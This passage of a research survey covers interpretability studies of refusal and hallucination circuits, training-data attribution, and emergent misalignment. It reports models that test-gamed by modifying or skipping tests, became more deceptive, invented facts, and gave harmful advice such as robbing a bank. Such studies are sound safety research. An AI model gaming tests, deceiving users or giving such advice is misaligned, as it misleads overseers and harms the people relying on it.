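| The chat format activates the "can't answer" features | Direct connection from features active on most chat prompts | None described; the link rests on the graph |
| Unfamiliar-name features strengthen them | Direct connection | Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal |
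| Known-answer features inhibit them | Direct connection | Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport; inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" |
| Known-answer features led to the Karpathy error | Weak activity, with inhibitory connections | Strong inhibition eventually produced a refusal; activating the same features for Batson produced an invented answer |

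The third link has the best support, because interventions in both directions changed the answer as predicted. Some behavioural evidence also supports the first. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". The same weights therefore produced a refusal in the chat format and an invented answer without it, although the question was also worded differently.

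The Karpathy result is harder to interpret. To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues generally set it to a negative multiple of its original activity, which does more than remove its contribution. A barely active feature may have contributed little to the original answer and still cause a refusal when pushed far enough below zero. Setting the features to exactly zero would better test whether their weak activity caused the error.

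Lindsey and colleagues had to make many of the interventions very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also warn that their method automatically makes some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the final answer. The published cases are successes, and the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

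### Do other models decline by default?

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognised various names. Some models often replied that they didn't know a name, while others never did and always wrote a confident biography. The second group may have no default towards declining to answer, or something may override it every time.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different order of events in ten tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. If $c$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and $a$ the highest score of any token that would begin an expression of ignorance, the margin is

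$$\Delta = c - a.$$

A positive margin favours answering. The margin was zero or positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer and trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The components that mattered made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those promoting an answer tended to act in earlier layers than those promoting abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering.

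This looks like the reverse of the circuit in Haiku, where declining is the default and recognising a name suppresses it. But the studies used different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues' questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the information needed to answer them. Many of them would contain no unfamiliar name, so a model could have the name-recognition circuit and still fail on them for another reason.

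The study's labels may also misdescribe what a component does, because the gates respond to the difference between its effects on answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a component does nothing on answerable questions and lowers the margin by 3 on unanswerable ones. Keeping it helps to separate the two, so training would leave its gate open, and the study's rule would label it "commitment-promoting" even though it only promotes abstention. This problem may explain why multiplying the output of the "abstention-promoting" components by as much as 1,000 left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged. If those components pushed toward abstention but too weakly, we would expect so large an increase to have had more effect.

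Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found little sign that Qwen3-1.7B has a general default of declining to answer. The 147 questions it declined, out of 784, were all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events mentioned a year. The model never declined questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei also found no single feature for invented answers, and suggests that the model attempts an answer by default and sometimes lacks the fact.

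Kazei also found three directions in Qwen's activations, at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another, that each made most invented answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of these became complete refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to write the opening words, without changing its activations, produced complete refusals just as often. So on this model the directions seem to control how an answer begins, and the opening words may then cause the complete refusals.

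That raises a question about the near-total refusal rate reported by Ferrando and colleagues, who identified refusals by searching for common phrases. In Kazei's experiments on the same model, Gemma 2 2B, 87% of responses became complete refusals when the push was longer than the activation vector, but only 30% to 40% did when it was shorter. Kazei steered along a different direction, so these results don't show that the earlier figure was wrong, but they suggest it might have been much lower with a weaker push or with a judge who read each response to the end.

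### One mechanism or two?

Under the name-recognition account, the model should decline to answer about volor pri octacap, as Haiku did for Michael Batkin. The name is completely unfamiliar, so nothing should inhibit the "can't answer" features. The account explains why a model would invent a paper by Karpathy much better than it explains why one would invent a maker for octacap.

Known-name features alone don't explain why a model would answer a question about octacap, a nonexistent medicine. Parts of the name might resemble real drug names closely enough to activate those features. The model might be one that has no strong default towards declining. Or it might register the name as unfamiliar and answer anyway, because a separate tendency to comply is stronger. That last possibility is the neuron account. A general tendency to comply would explain the octacap answer, but not why the same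 model names a paper for Karpathy and declines to name one for Batson.

The two accounts could also describe the same thing in different units. If $d$ is the known-name direction, one layer's neurons contribute

$$\sum_j z_j\,(w_j \cdot d)$$

to it, where $z_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the vector it writes along. If a few H-Neurons supplied most of this sum, researchers would have found one mechanism twice. This is less far-fetched than it once seemed, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons can be as sparse a basis for describing a model as the features from sparse autoencoders. A short list of neurons need not be a cruder description than a short list of features.

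Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for testing whether H-Neurons act through name-recognition features, since both research groups studied it. Suppose tripling the activity of its H-Neurons raised the share of invented drug makers from 40% to 70%. A researcher could repeat the experiment while holding the name-recognition features at their original activity. If the share rose only to 42%, nearly all of the neurons' effect would pass through those features, whereas a rise to 68% would mean the neurons act mostly by another route.

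The researcher would also need to run the reverse experiment, steering the known-name feature while holding the H-Neurons at their original activity, because some of these neurons may lie in later layers than the features and pass on their effect. If each intervention still worked with the other components held fixed, there would be two mechanisms. If one stopped working, the neurons and features would be successive parts of the same mechanism.

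Questions that combine a familiar name with a false premise, such as the one about aspirin's manufacturer moving to the Moon, would also help. Aspirin should activate the known-name features whether or not the premise is true, so those features can't be what makes the model reject this question. If turning down the H-Neurons made the model correct the premise without changing those features, it would be hard to argue that the two accounts describe one mechanism.

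There may well be more than two. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to errors where the model gives a wrong number, and others to errors where it replaces one entity with another. This link comes from inspecting responses on which each feature was highly active, not from an intervention. If it is right, a single set of "hallucination" components would be too simple an explanation even for ordinary factual errors.

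### Bible verses and the number 9.11

Some language models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or 9.8. This error doesn't involve unfamiliar names, and the question contains the information needed to avoid it. In 2024 the research lab Transluce examined the error in Llama 3.1 8B, using an interface that shows which neurons are active and briefly describes each one. Many of the active neurons had descriptions related to dates, such as September 11th, or to Bible verses. Switching off such neurons led the model to answer correctly.

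The descriptions came from an 8-billion-parameter language model that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained to describe neurons from examples of text that activate them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they applied it to every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. But even an accurate description covers only what a neuron responds to, and the same neuron may do something else when the model compares two numbers.

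The intervention supports the claim that the activity of these neurons contributed to the error, but it doesn't show how training led to it. Transluce inferred the role of training from the kinds of text that activate the neurons. A model that had read many dates and verses might treat 9.11 as larger than 9.8 because September 11th comes after September 8th, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8. Software version 9.11 also comes after version 9.8, so text about software could have taught the model the same ordering.

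*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) traces the same error to different components, attention heads in the same model, and proposes that it depends on the format of the prompt. In its official chat format, the model answered the question about 9.8 and 9.11 wrongly every time. The study contrasts this with a plain format that begins with "Q:". If format decides the answer, an association with Bible verses can't be the whole explanation, because both prompts contain the same numbers. The study also lists a feature that it labels "length confusion", which would fit the simpler mistake of treating the decimal with more digits as the larger number.

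These accounts could all be partly right. The format might determine which heads are active, and those heads might determine how much the verse neurons affect the answer. Further interventions on the finished model could reveal that sequence, but not whether training on Bible verses caused the mistake. Testing that would require training a model on text without numbered verses and asking it which number is larger.

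## Changing the training data to see which components form

If a model trained without numbered Bible verses no longer said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the verses would be a cause of the error. But removing them would have changed many parts of the model, so this result alone wouldn't show that the verses act through the neurons that respond to them. To show that training data causes a failure through a particular component, researchers would need to run three experiments:

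- Change the data and train again. The component and the failure should both change.
- Change the component in the trained model. The failure should change.
- Train on the original data with the component blocked, for example by holding its activity at zero at every step. The failure should not develop, or should develop much less.

Changing the training data isn't enough to show that a component contributes to a failure, because the same text could strengthen each separately. Changing the component in the trained model tests whether it contributes to the failure, but not how the component formed. Training with the component blocked measures how much of the data's effect on the failure depends on it. The experiment on the trained model is still needed, because a component might help a model learn a behavior that the trained model can then produce without that component.

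### A worked example

Suppose we suspect that a model invents drug makers because its training text included quiz sites where nobody ever admits to not knowing an answer. We train four versions of the model and ask each one about medicines that don't exist, such as volor pri octacap. These numbers are invented:

| Training text | Component during training | Answers that invent a maker |
|---|---|---|
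| With quiz sites | Free | 40% |
| Without quiz sites | Free | 5% |
| With quiz sites | Blocked | 12% |
| Without quiz sites | Blocked | 5% |

Training on the quiz sites raises the failure rate by 35 percentage points when the component can develop and by 7 when it is blocked, so 28 of the 35 points depend on the component. We need the last row because blocking the component could lower the failure rate regardless of the training data. If that row were 1% instead of 5%, the quiz sites would add 11 points with the component blocked, and only 24 points would depend on the component.

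This is mediation analysis applied to training. The researcher changes the training data instead of the prompt, and has to train a new model for each measurement instead of running the same one again. When a component is ablated in a finished model, later layers can compensate only with what they have already learned, but a model trained with the component blocked can learn another way to produce the same behaviour. Even if the blocked version had invented makers 38% of the time, the component might still cause most of the inventions in the ordinary version. A small drop in failures therefore doesn't refute the link, though a large drop is good evidence for it.

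Researchers have already intervened on components during training, but to study abilities rather than failures. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes experiments that fixed activations at chosen values while a model trained, to find out how the parts of a circuit form. The paper calls the method "artificial optogenetics", after the technique neuroscientists use to control neurons with light.

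Blocking a component can also change more than the behaviour of interest. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, in models trained to fill in missing words. They manipulated this specialisation during training and showed that the models needed it to develop grammatical abilities. But it also competed with other useful traits, and briefly suppressing it improved the models. In our example, blocking the component might reduce inventions by improving or damaging the model as a whole. We would therefore also want to block random components of the same size, and to test each version on facts about real medicines.

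### Estimating the effect of one training example

Before changing the data, we need to know which examples to change. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how removing an example and retraining would affect the model. Measuring this directly would mean retraining once for each example, which would take too much compute for a corpus of millions.

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. We now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new weights minimise

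$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta).$$

The gradient of the average loss was zero at $\hat\theta$. When the weights move by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, it becomes roughly $H\,\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. At the new minimum, this must cancel the pull of the extra example:

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

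Let $f$ be any measure of the model that varies smoothly with its weights, such as the probability it gives to a company name. Then $f$ changes by about $\epsilon$ times the influence of $z$, which is

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

In a model with a single weight, the loss on $z$ might have a gradient of −2, so raising the weight would lower that loss. If the average loss has a curvature of 4 and raising the weight by 1 would raise $f$ by 0.3, the influence of $z$ is $-0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 0.15$. Deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, so with 1,000 examples, $f$ would fall by 0.00015.

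For a model with 14 million weights, the Hessian has about 200 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates the curvature from the layer's inputs and gradients.

The derivation of influence scores also assumes that training reached a minimum and that the change to the data is small. Neither assumption is likely to hold when someone deletes a large share of a language model's training text. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines related methods that follow a model through its training. It finds errors from using formulas that don't match the optimiser and from assuming that the effect of a change is linear. Influence scores are therefore predictions, and researchers have to retrain the model to check them.

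### Tracing an induction head to its data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training text behind a single component. They replaced $f$ with a measure $f_c$ of what the component does, and restricted the calculation to the component's own weights $\theta_c$:

$$I_c(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_c} L(z)^{\top}\, \hat{H}_{\theta_c}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c} f_c(\theta),$$

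where $\hat{H}_{\theta_c}$ is the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian for those weights alone. A high score predicts that seeing more of $z$ would strengthen the component.

Chen, Luo and Pan mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that copy tokens from earlier in the text. If a text contains "volor pri octacap" and later "volor" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "volor" and raises the probability of "pri". To measure this, they gave the model repeated blocks of random tokens and calculated how much the head's output raised the score of the correct token to copy. They used random tokens so that a head couldn't do well by memorising common phrases. They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and supply information that induction heads use.

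The experiments used four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan scored every training sample from the period in which the heads form. For the 14-million-parameter model, this was 1,024,000 samples over 1,000 training steps. They then trained the models again. In one version, they prevented the highest-scoring samples, up to about 10% of the total, from affecting the weights. In another, they repeated the highest-scoring samples.

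Chen, Luo and Pan found that deleting these samples made induction heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The samples with the highest scores for induction heads were very repetitive. Many were XML or LaTeX, and others were program code, database rows, or meaningless strings that repeated the same few letters.

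Random deletion is a weak control because it leaves the mixture of text unchanged. For repetition, a stricter control added samples that matched the chosen ones in their repeated pairs and triples of tokens and in other properties, such as subject area. The chosen samples still had a larger effect, so the influence scores must capture more than short repeated phrases.

They then tested whether the patterns in the text were enough to raise the induction score. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the top samples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the score by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, the gain was 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns extracted from that model's own top samples. This supports the view that repetitive structure matters more than what the text is about.

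The formula omits some ways that training text could help form a head. For example, text that strengthens a previous-token head also helps the induction head that relies on it, but the formula doesn't count this effect because it covers only the induction head's own weights. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that their method is not a complete mediation analysis.

In larger models, a function may also move from one head to another. In the 160-million-parameter model, the same change to the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. In the smallest model, no score changed by much more than 0.1, and most moved in the same direction. Training with a head blocked would have the same problem, because other heads could take over its function.

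### Whether the deleted text was necessary

With the high-scoring samples deleted, the heads formed later but still formed, and the models eventually reached about the same scores as models that had seen the samples repeated. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude from the deletions that the samples are necessary for the heads to develop, but they were necessary only for the heads to form as early as they did. Chen, Luo and Pan themselves describe the eventual formation of the heads as a collective property of the training text.

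One explanation is that a head forms once the model has seen enough repetition. Suppose it takes a million useful repetitions and each training step supplies 1,000, so the head forms after 1,000 steps. If a tenth of the samples contain half of the repetitions, deleting those samples would delay the head until step 2,000 and make no other difference. The measured influence was about this uneven, with the top 10% of samples accounting for up to half of the total positive influence. High-scoring samples were also spread evenly through training instead of arriving just before the heads appeared.

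Chen, Luo and Pan also ignored a random 95% of the samples in the training period, and the induction scores still rose, which is further evidence that no small set of samples is responsible. However, this is like training on batches that are 20 times smaller but contain the same kinds of text. The heads evidently need much less text than they usually get, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they could form without repetition.

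Two other studies came closer to removing repetition altogether. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measured how each attention head in a two-layer, 3-million-parameter model would respond to small changes in the training text. They used this to find the tokens most closely tied to induction, then changed how much those tokens counted during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on any token it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text, though the model still received those tokens as input.

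| Model size | What the researchers excluded from the training signal | What happened to induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 160 million | The most influential samples, up to about 10% | They formed later and reached similar scores |
| 3 million | The tokens most closely tied to induction | Almost none formed |
| 1 billion | The 31.7% of tokens predictable by copying | One strong head instead of 12, out of 128 heads |

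Wang and Murfet trained four models in each condition. When they made the tokens count four times as much as usual, the heads formed sooner, and a model often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for the model whose training did not reward copying.

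A training signal that rewards copying therefore seems close to necessary for strong induction heads to form, but no particular tenth of the samples is necessary. A developer who tries to prevent a failure by deleting the most influential tenth of the text behind an unwanted component might only delay the component's formation if the remaining text contains the same pattern.

### Copying and in-context learning

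Many researchers have suspected that induction heads underlie in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to improve its predictions. Chen, Luo and Pan measured this ability by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the first 50. They found that in-context learning improved when their changes to the data strengthened the induction heads and got worse when the changes weakened them. They call this direct causal evidence for the link, but acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

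Induction heads and in-context learning could quite plausibly have a common cause, since repetitive text might strengthen the heads and also teach the model other ways to use a long context. Chen, Luo and Pan switched off an induction head in a trained model, and the model became worse at copying random patterns, so the head contributes to copying. But they didn't measure in-context learning more broadly in that test, and they didn't train a model with the heads blocked.

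Their measure may also mostly reflect copying. Şahin and colleagues found that loss on later tokens usually drops suddenly when induction heads appear, but this sudden improvement disappears if one counts only tokens the model couldn't have copied. They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The model with few induction heads averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt contained the correct answer, so copying couldn't help, the model with few induction heads scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

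The training signal that builds strong induction heads is not needed for this kind of in-context learning, so the claim that induction heads cause in-context learning is safest when limited to copying. Accuracy was low for both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each, although two further runs showed similar trends. Şahin and colleagues also suppressed the heads by changing the training signal, which is less direct than blocking the heads themselves. If this in-context learning had also disappeared, they couldn't have told whether it depended on the heads or on the missing training signal.

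### From abilities to failures

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* explains the origin of an ability rather than a failure, and its retraining experiments only cover models with up to 160 million parameters. For two OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen, Luo and Pan calculated influence scores and inspected the top samples but did no retraining. The repetition in these samples was often more abstract, such as tables and reused templates, but this result is only qualitative.

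*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that developers could use data attribution to filter out text that leads to unwanted behaviour, or even to the mechanisms behind it. The closest attempt is probably *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026). It concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad material, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Instead of measuring the influence of each example on one bad answer, Kowal and colleagues measured its influence on

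$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta),$$

where $a$ is the model's activations on a test prompt $x$ and $v$ is a direction associated with an "evil" persona. Unlike Chen, Luo and Pan, they did not restrict the calculation to the weights of one component.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets in which half of the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less "evil" than removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. Comparing the direction with the model's activations on each training example was much faster, taking 57 seconds instead of 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. However, this method sometimes failed when the bad examples were mathematical mistakes, which have little obvious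 connection with evil.

These results show that an internal direction can help researchers find the data that causes a failure, but not that the data acts through that direction. The direction might be active on bad examples and help sort them even if the retrained model fails for some other reason. To find out, researchers would have to train on the full dataset with the direction blocked.

Other work links training data to failures without examining components. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unintended behaviours of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, to patterns in its later training data and tested the connection by removing data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the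 examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The influence scores predicted more than how harmful the advice looked. When Paulo and colleagues instead removed the fifth of the data that a separate classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly. But the five-point drop from removing examples by influence score was small, and training on a random 5% of the data reproduced roughly the full rate. As with induction heads, the remaining examples could largely replace the removed ones.

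In one small experiment, Wang and Murfet changed which method a model learned, and therefore how it failed, by changing the training data. They trained models to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, using data on which counting the parentheses always gave the right answer. Models that learned to count failed on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each kind but are badly nested. The models averaged 31% accuracy on such strings. When Wang and Murfet added more strings of a type they expected to favour counting, all 100 newly trained models learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding a different type instead raised accuracy to about 50%. Counting and checking the nesting give the same answer on all the added strings, so the training data never included an example of the failure.

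However, Wang and Murfet used a model's answers to the badly nested strings to decide which method it had learned. The same answers measured both the mechanism and the failure, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other. A component-level test would need to identify the counting mechanism independently of those answers, change it, and see whether the model stopped accepting "))((".

For the octacap question, the H-Neurons that Gao and colleagues reported would be natural components to test. A researcher could apply the influence formula to those neurons' weights, using their activity on questions about invented medicines as $f_c$. But the neurons seem to form during pre-training, so testing them with blocked training would mean repeating pre-training for a model large enough to answer such questions. Failures that arise in later training take much less compute to study, because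 researchers need to repeat only that stage. Paulo and colleagues, for example, trained 12 models for each filtered dataset.

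## Failures followed from training data through components to behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, a serious failure that researchers can produce by fine-tuning a model, which means briefly training it further on a small dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

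Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on either dataset didn't produce broad misalignment, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. They suggested that when the user asks for flawed code, an assistant doesn't have to be malicious to provide it.

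Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model trained on the teaching control could still give misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on it and asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and almost none of the answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 7.1% when they put the same questions inside a request about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3%.

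The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to questions in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The rate of misalignment depends heavily on the model and the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, a study by Turner and colleagues reached a rate of 40% in a model with 14 billion parameters, with 99% of its answers still coherent.

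### The toxic-persona feature

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using some of its pre-training text. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test prompts increased most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

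Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original model misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in the feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

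The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters in pre-training, some of them malicious. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so training strengthens that character, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. The results pass the first two parts of our test, since changing the data changed both the feature and the failure, and changing the feature changed the failure.

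The steering evidence has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to choose the features and to measure the effects of steering, which favours features that happen to work on those prompts. They partly addressed this by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, where the toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Second, as with the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, subtracting a direction can push a feature below its normal level, so the result doesn't show how much misalignment would remain if the feature were only returned to normal.

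The toxic-persona feature also can't explain everything the fine-tuned models did. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate can hide such differences. Researchers who rely on a single rate can also mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour.

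The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The feature's activity may have to reach a certain level before it changes the model's answers, or the 44 prompts may have missed rare failures.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features caused misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then traced the features to documents in an open pre-training corpus and found recurring stories about villains and domination. As with influence functions, testing this link requires removing the stories and training again.

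### Cheating at code and inventing facts

A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to our example of the invented medicine. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that involved cheating, such as modifying or skipping the tests the code was supposed to pass. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. But compared with a model trained on honest answers, it more often made up facts about events after its training data ended and answered confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have.

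The toxic-persona feature was more active in the cheating model than in the honest one. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it invent facts more often. These results connect the training data, the feature and a form of hallucination, even though the training data was code.

The connection is not fully established, because turning up the feature in the original model shows only that it can cause made-up facts. To test whether it caused them in the cheating model, a researcher would need to turn the feature down in that model and count the made-up facts again. The effect also depended on the model or the kind of training. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful answers, became more deceptive but did not make up more facts.

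### Training the misalignment away

Wang and colleagues found that a little more fine-tuning reversed emergent misalignment. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, although the paper gives 120). Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

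*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to check how the good and bad examples differ. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, but the speed was largely an artefact of response length. After the researchers corrected for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. These results don't refute the experiments on GPT-4o, but the health-advice experiment would be worth repeating with answers of matched length.

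A model may also recover only on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The rate of misaligned answers was then close to zero on ordinary questions, but ten times as high, at 0.41%, when they asked for the answer as a Python string. The gap was much larger when they mixed good and bad data from the start. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time normally and 25.0% of the time with the Python format.

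A researcher who measured the toxic-persona feature only on ordinary questions might think it had returned to normal, even if it still became active on prompts that resembled the bad training data.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

The third part of our test is to train on the original bad data while blocking the component. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice to make it misaligned, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had changed. They kept 20 features that could be steered to cause misalignment in the original model and to reduce it in the misaligned one.

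They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activity in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. For the features that misalignment increases, the set $K^+$, the penalty is the average over tokens of

$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2.$$

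A corresponding term covers features that misalignment decreases. If a feature in $K^+$ has activity 2 in the original model and training raises it to 5, it adds 9 to the penalty. If training lowers it to 1, it adds nothing. The features can therefore stay as active as they were before fine-tuning, so this blocks more precisely than holding them at zero. A number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

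| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0% |
| Bad financial advice, no penalty | 40% |
| Bad financial advice, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 21% |
| Bad financial advice, $\lambda = 100{,}000$ | 2.8% |

The original model was never misaligned on these prompts, so the failure rate that the penalty lowered must have depended on the data. About 37 of the 40 percentage points seem to depend on the blocked features. But at the strongest setting, 12% of answers were incoherent, and some of these might otherwise have been misaligned. A variant that froze all the layers after the features lowered misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

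Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used good controls. They tested the models on prompts that they hadn't used to choose the features. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed, reduced misalignment partly or not at all. Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six subjects, a moderate penalty cut misalignment by 93% and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data almost as reliably as they did without the penalty, so the penalty mainly stopped the behaviour from spreading beyond that kind of advice.

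However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to get around the blocked features. Copying the original model's activations at the blocked layer into the misaligned model at each new token eliminated the misalignment, so the cause still passed through that layer or arose before it. They searched again and found other features in that layer that could cause misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the misalignment rate lower.

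Another possibility is that the original 20 features changed meaning during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is less likely, partly because the sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the layer's activations accurately. That is only weak evidence, since the reconstruction could stay accurate even if a few features changed meaning. Either way, the 20 features account for most of the effect in a short training run, but a model can become misaligned without increasing them.

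Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) blocks components more literally. It removes the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, then runs the finished model without the ablation. This tests whether the model can learn the failure without using those directions. But the ablation also removes whatever the directions contributed before fine-tuning. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to apply the same ablation while training on good data.

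### Adding a persona vector during training

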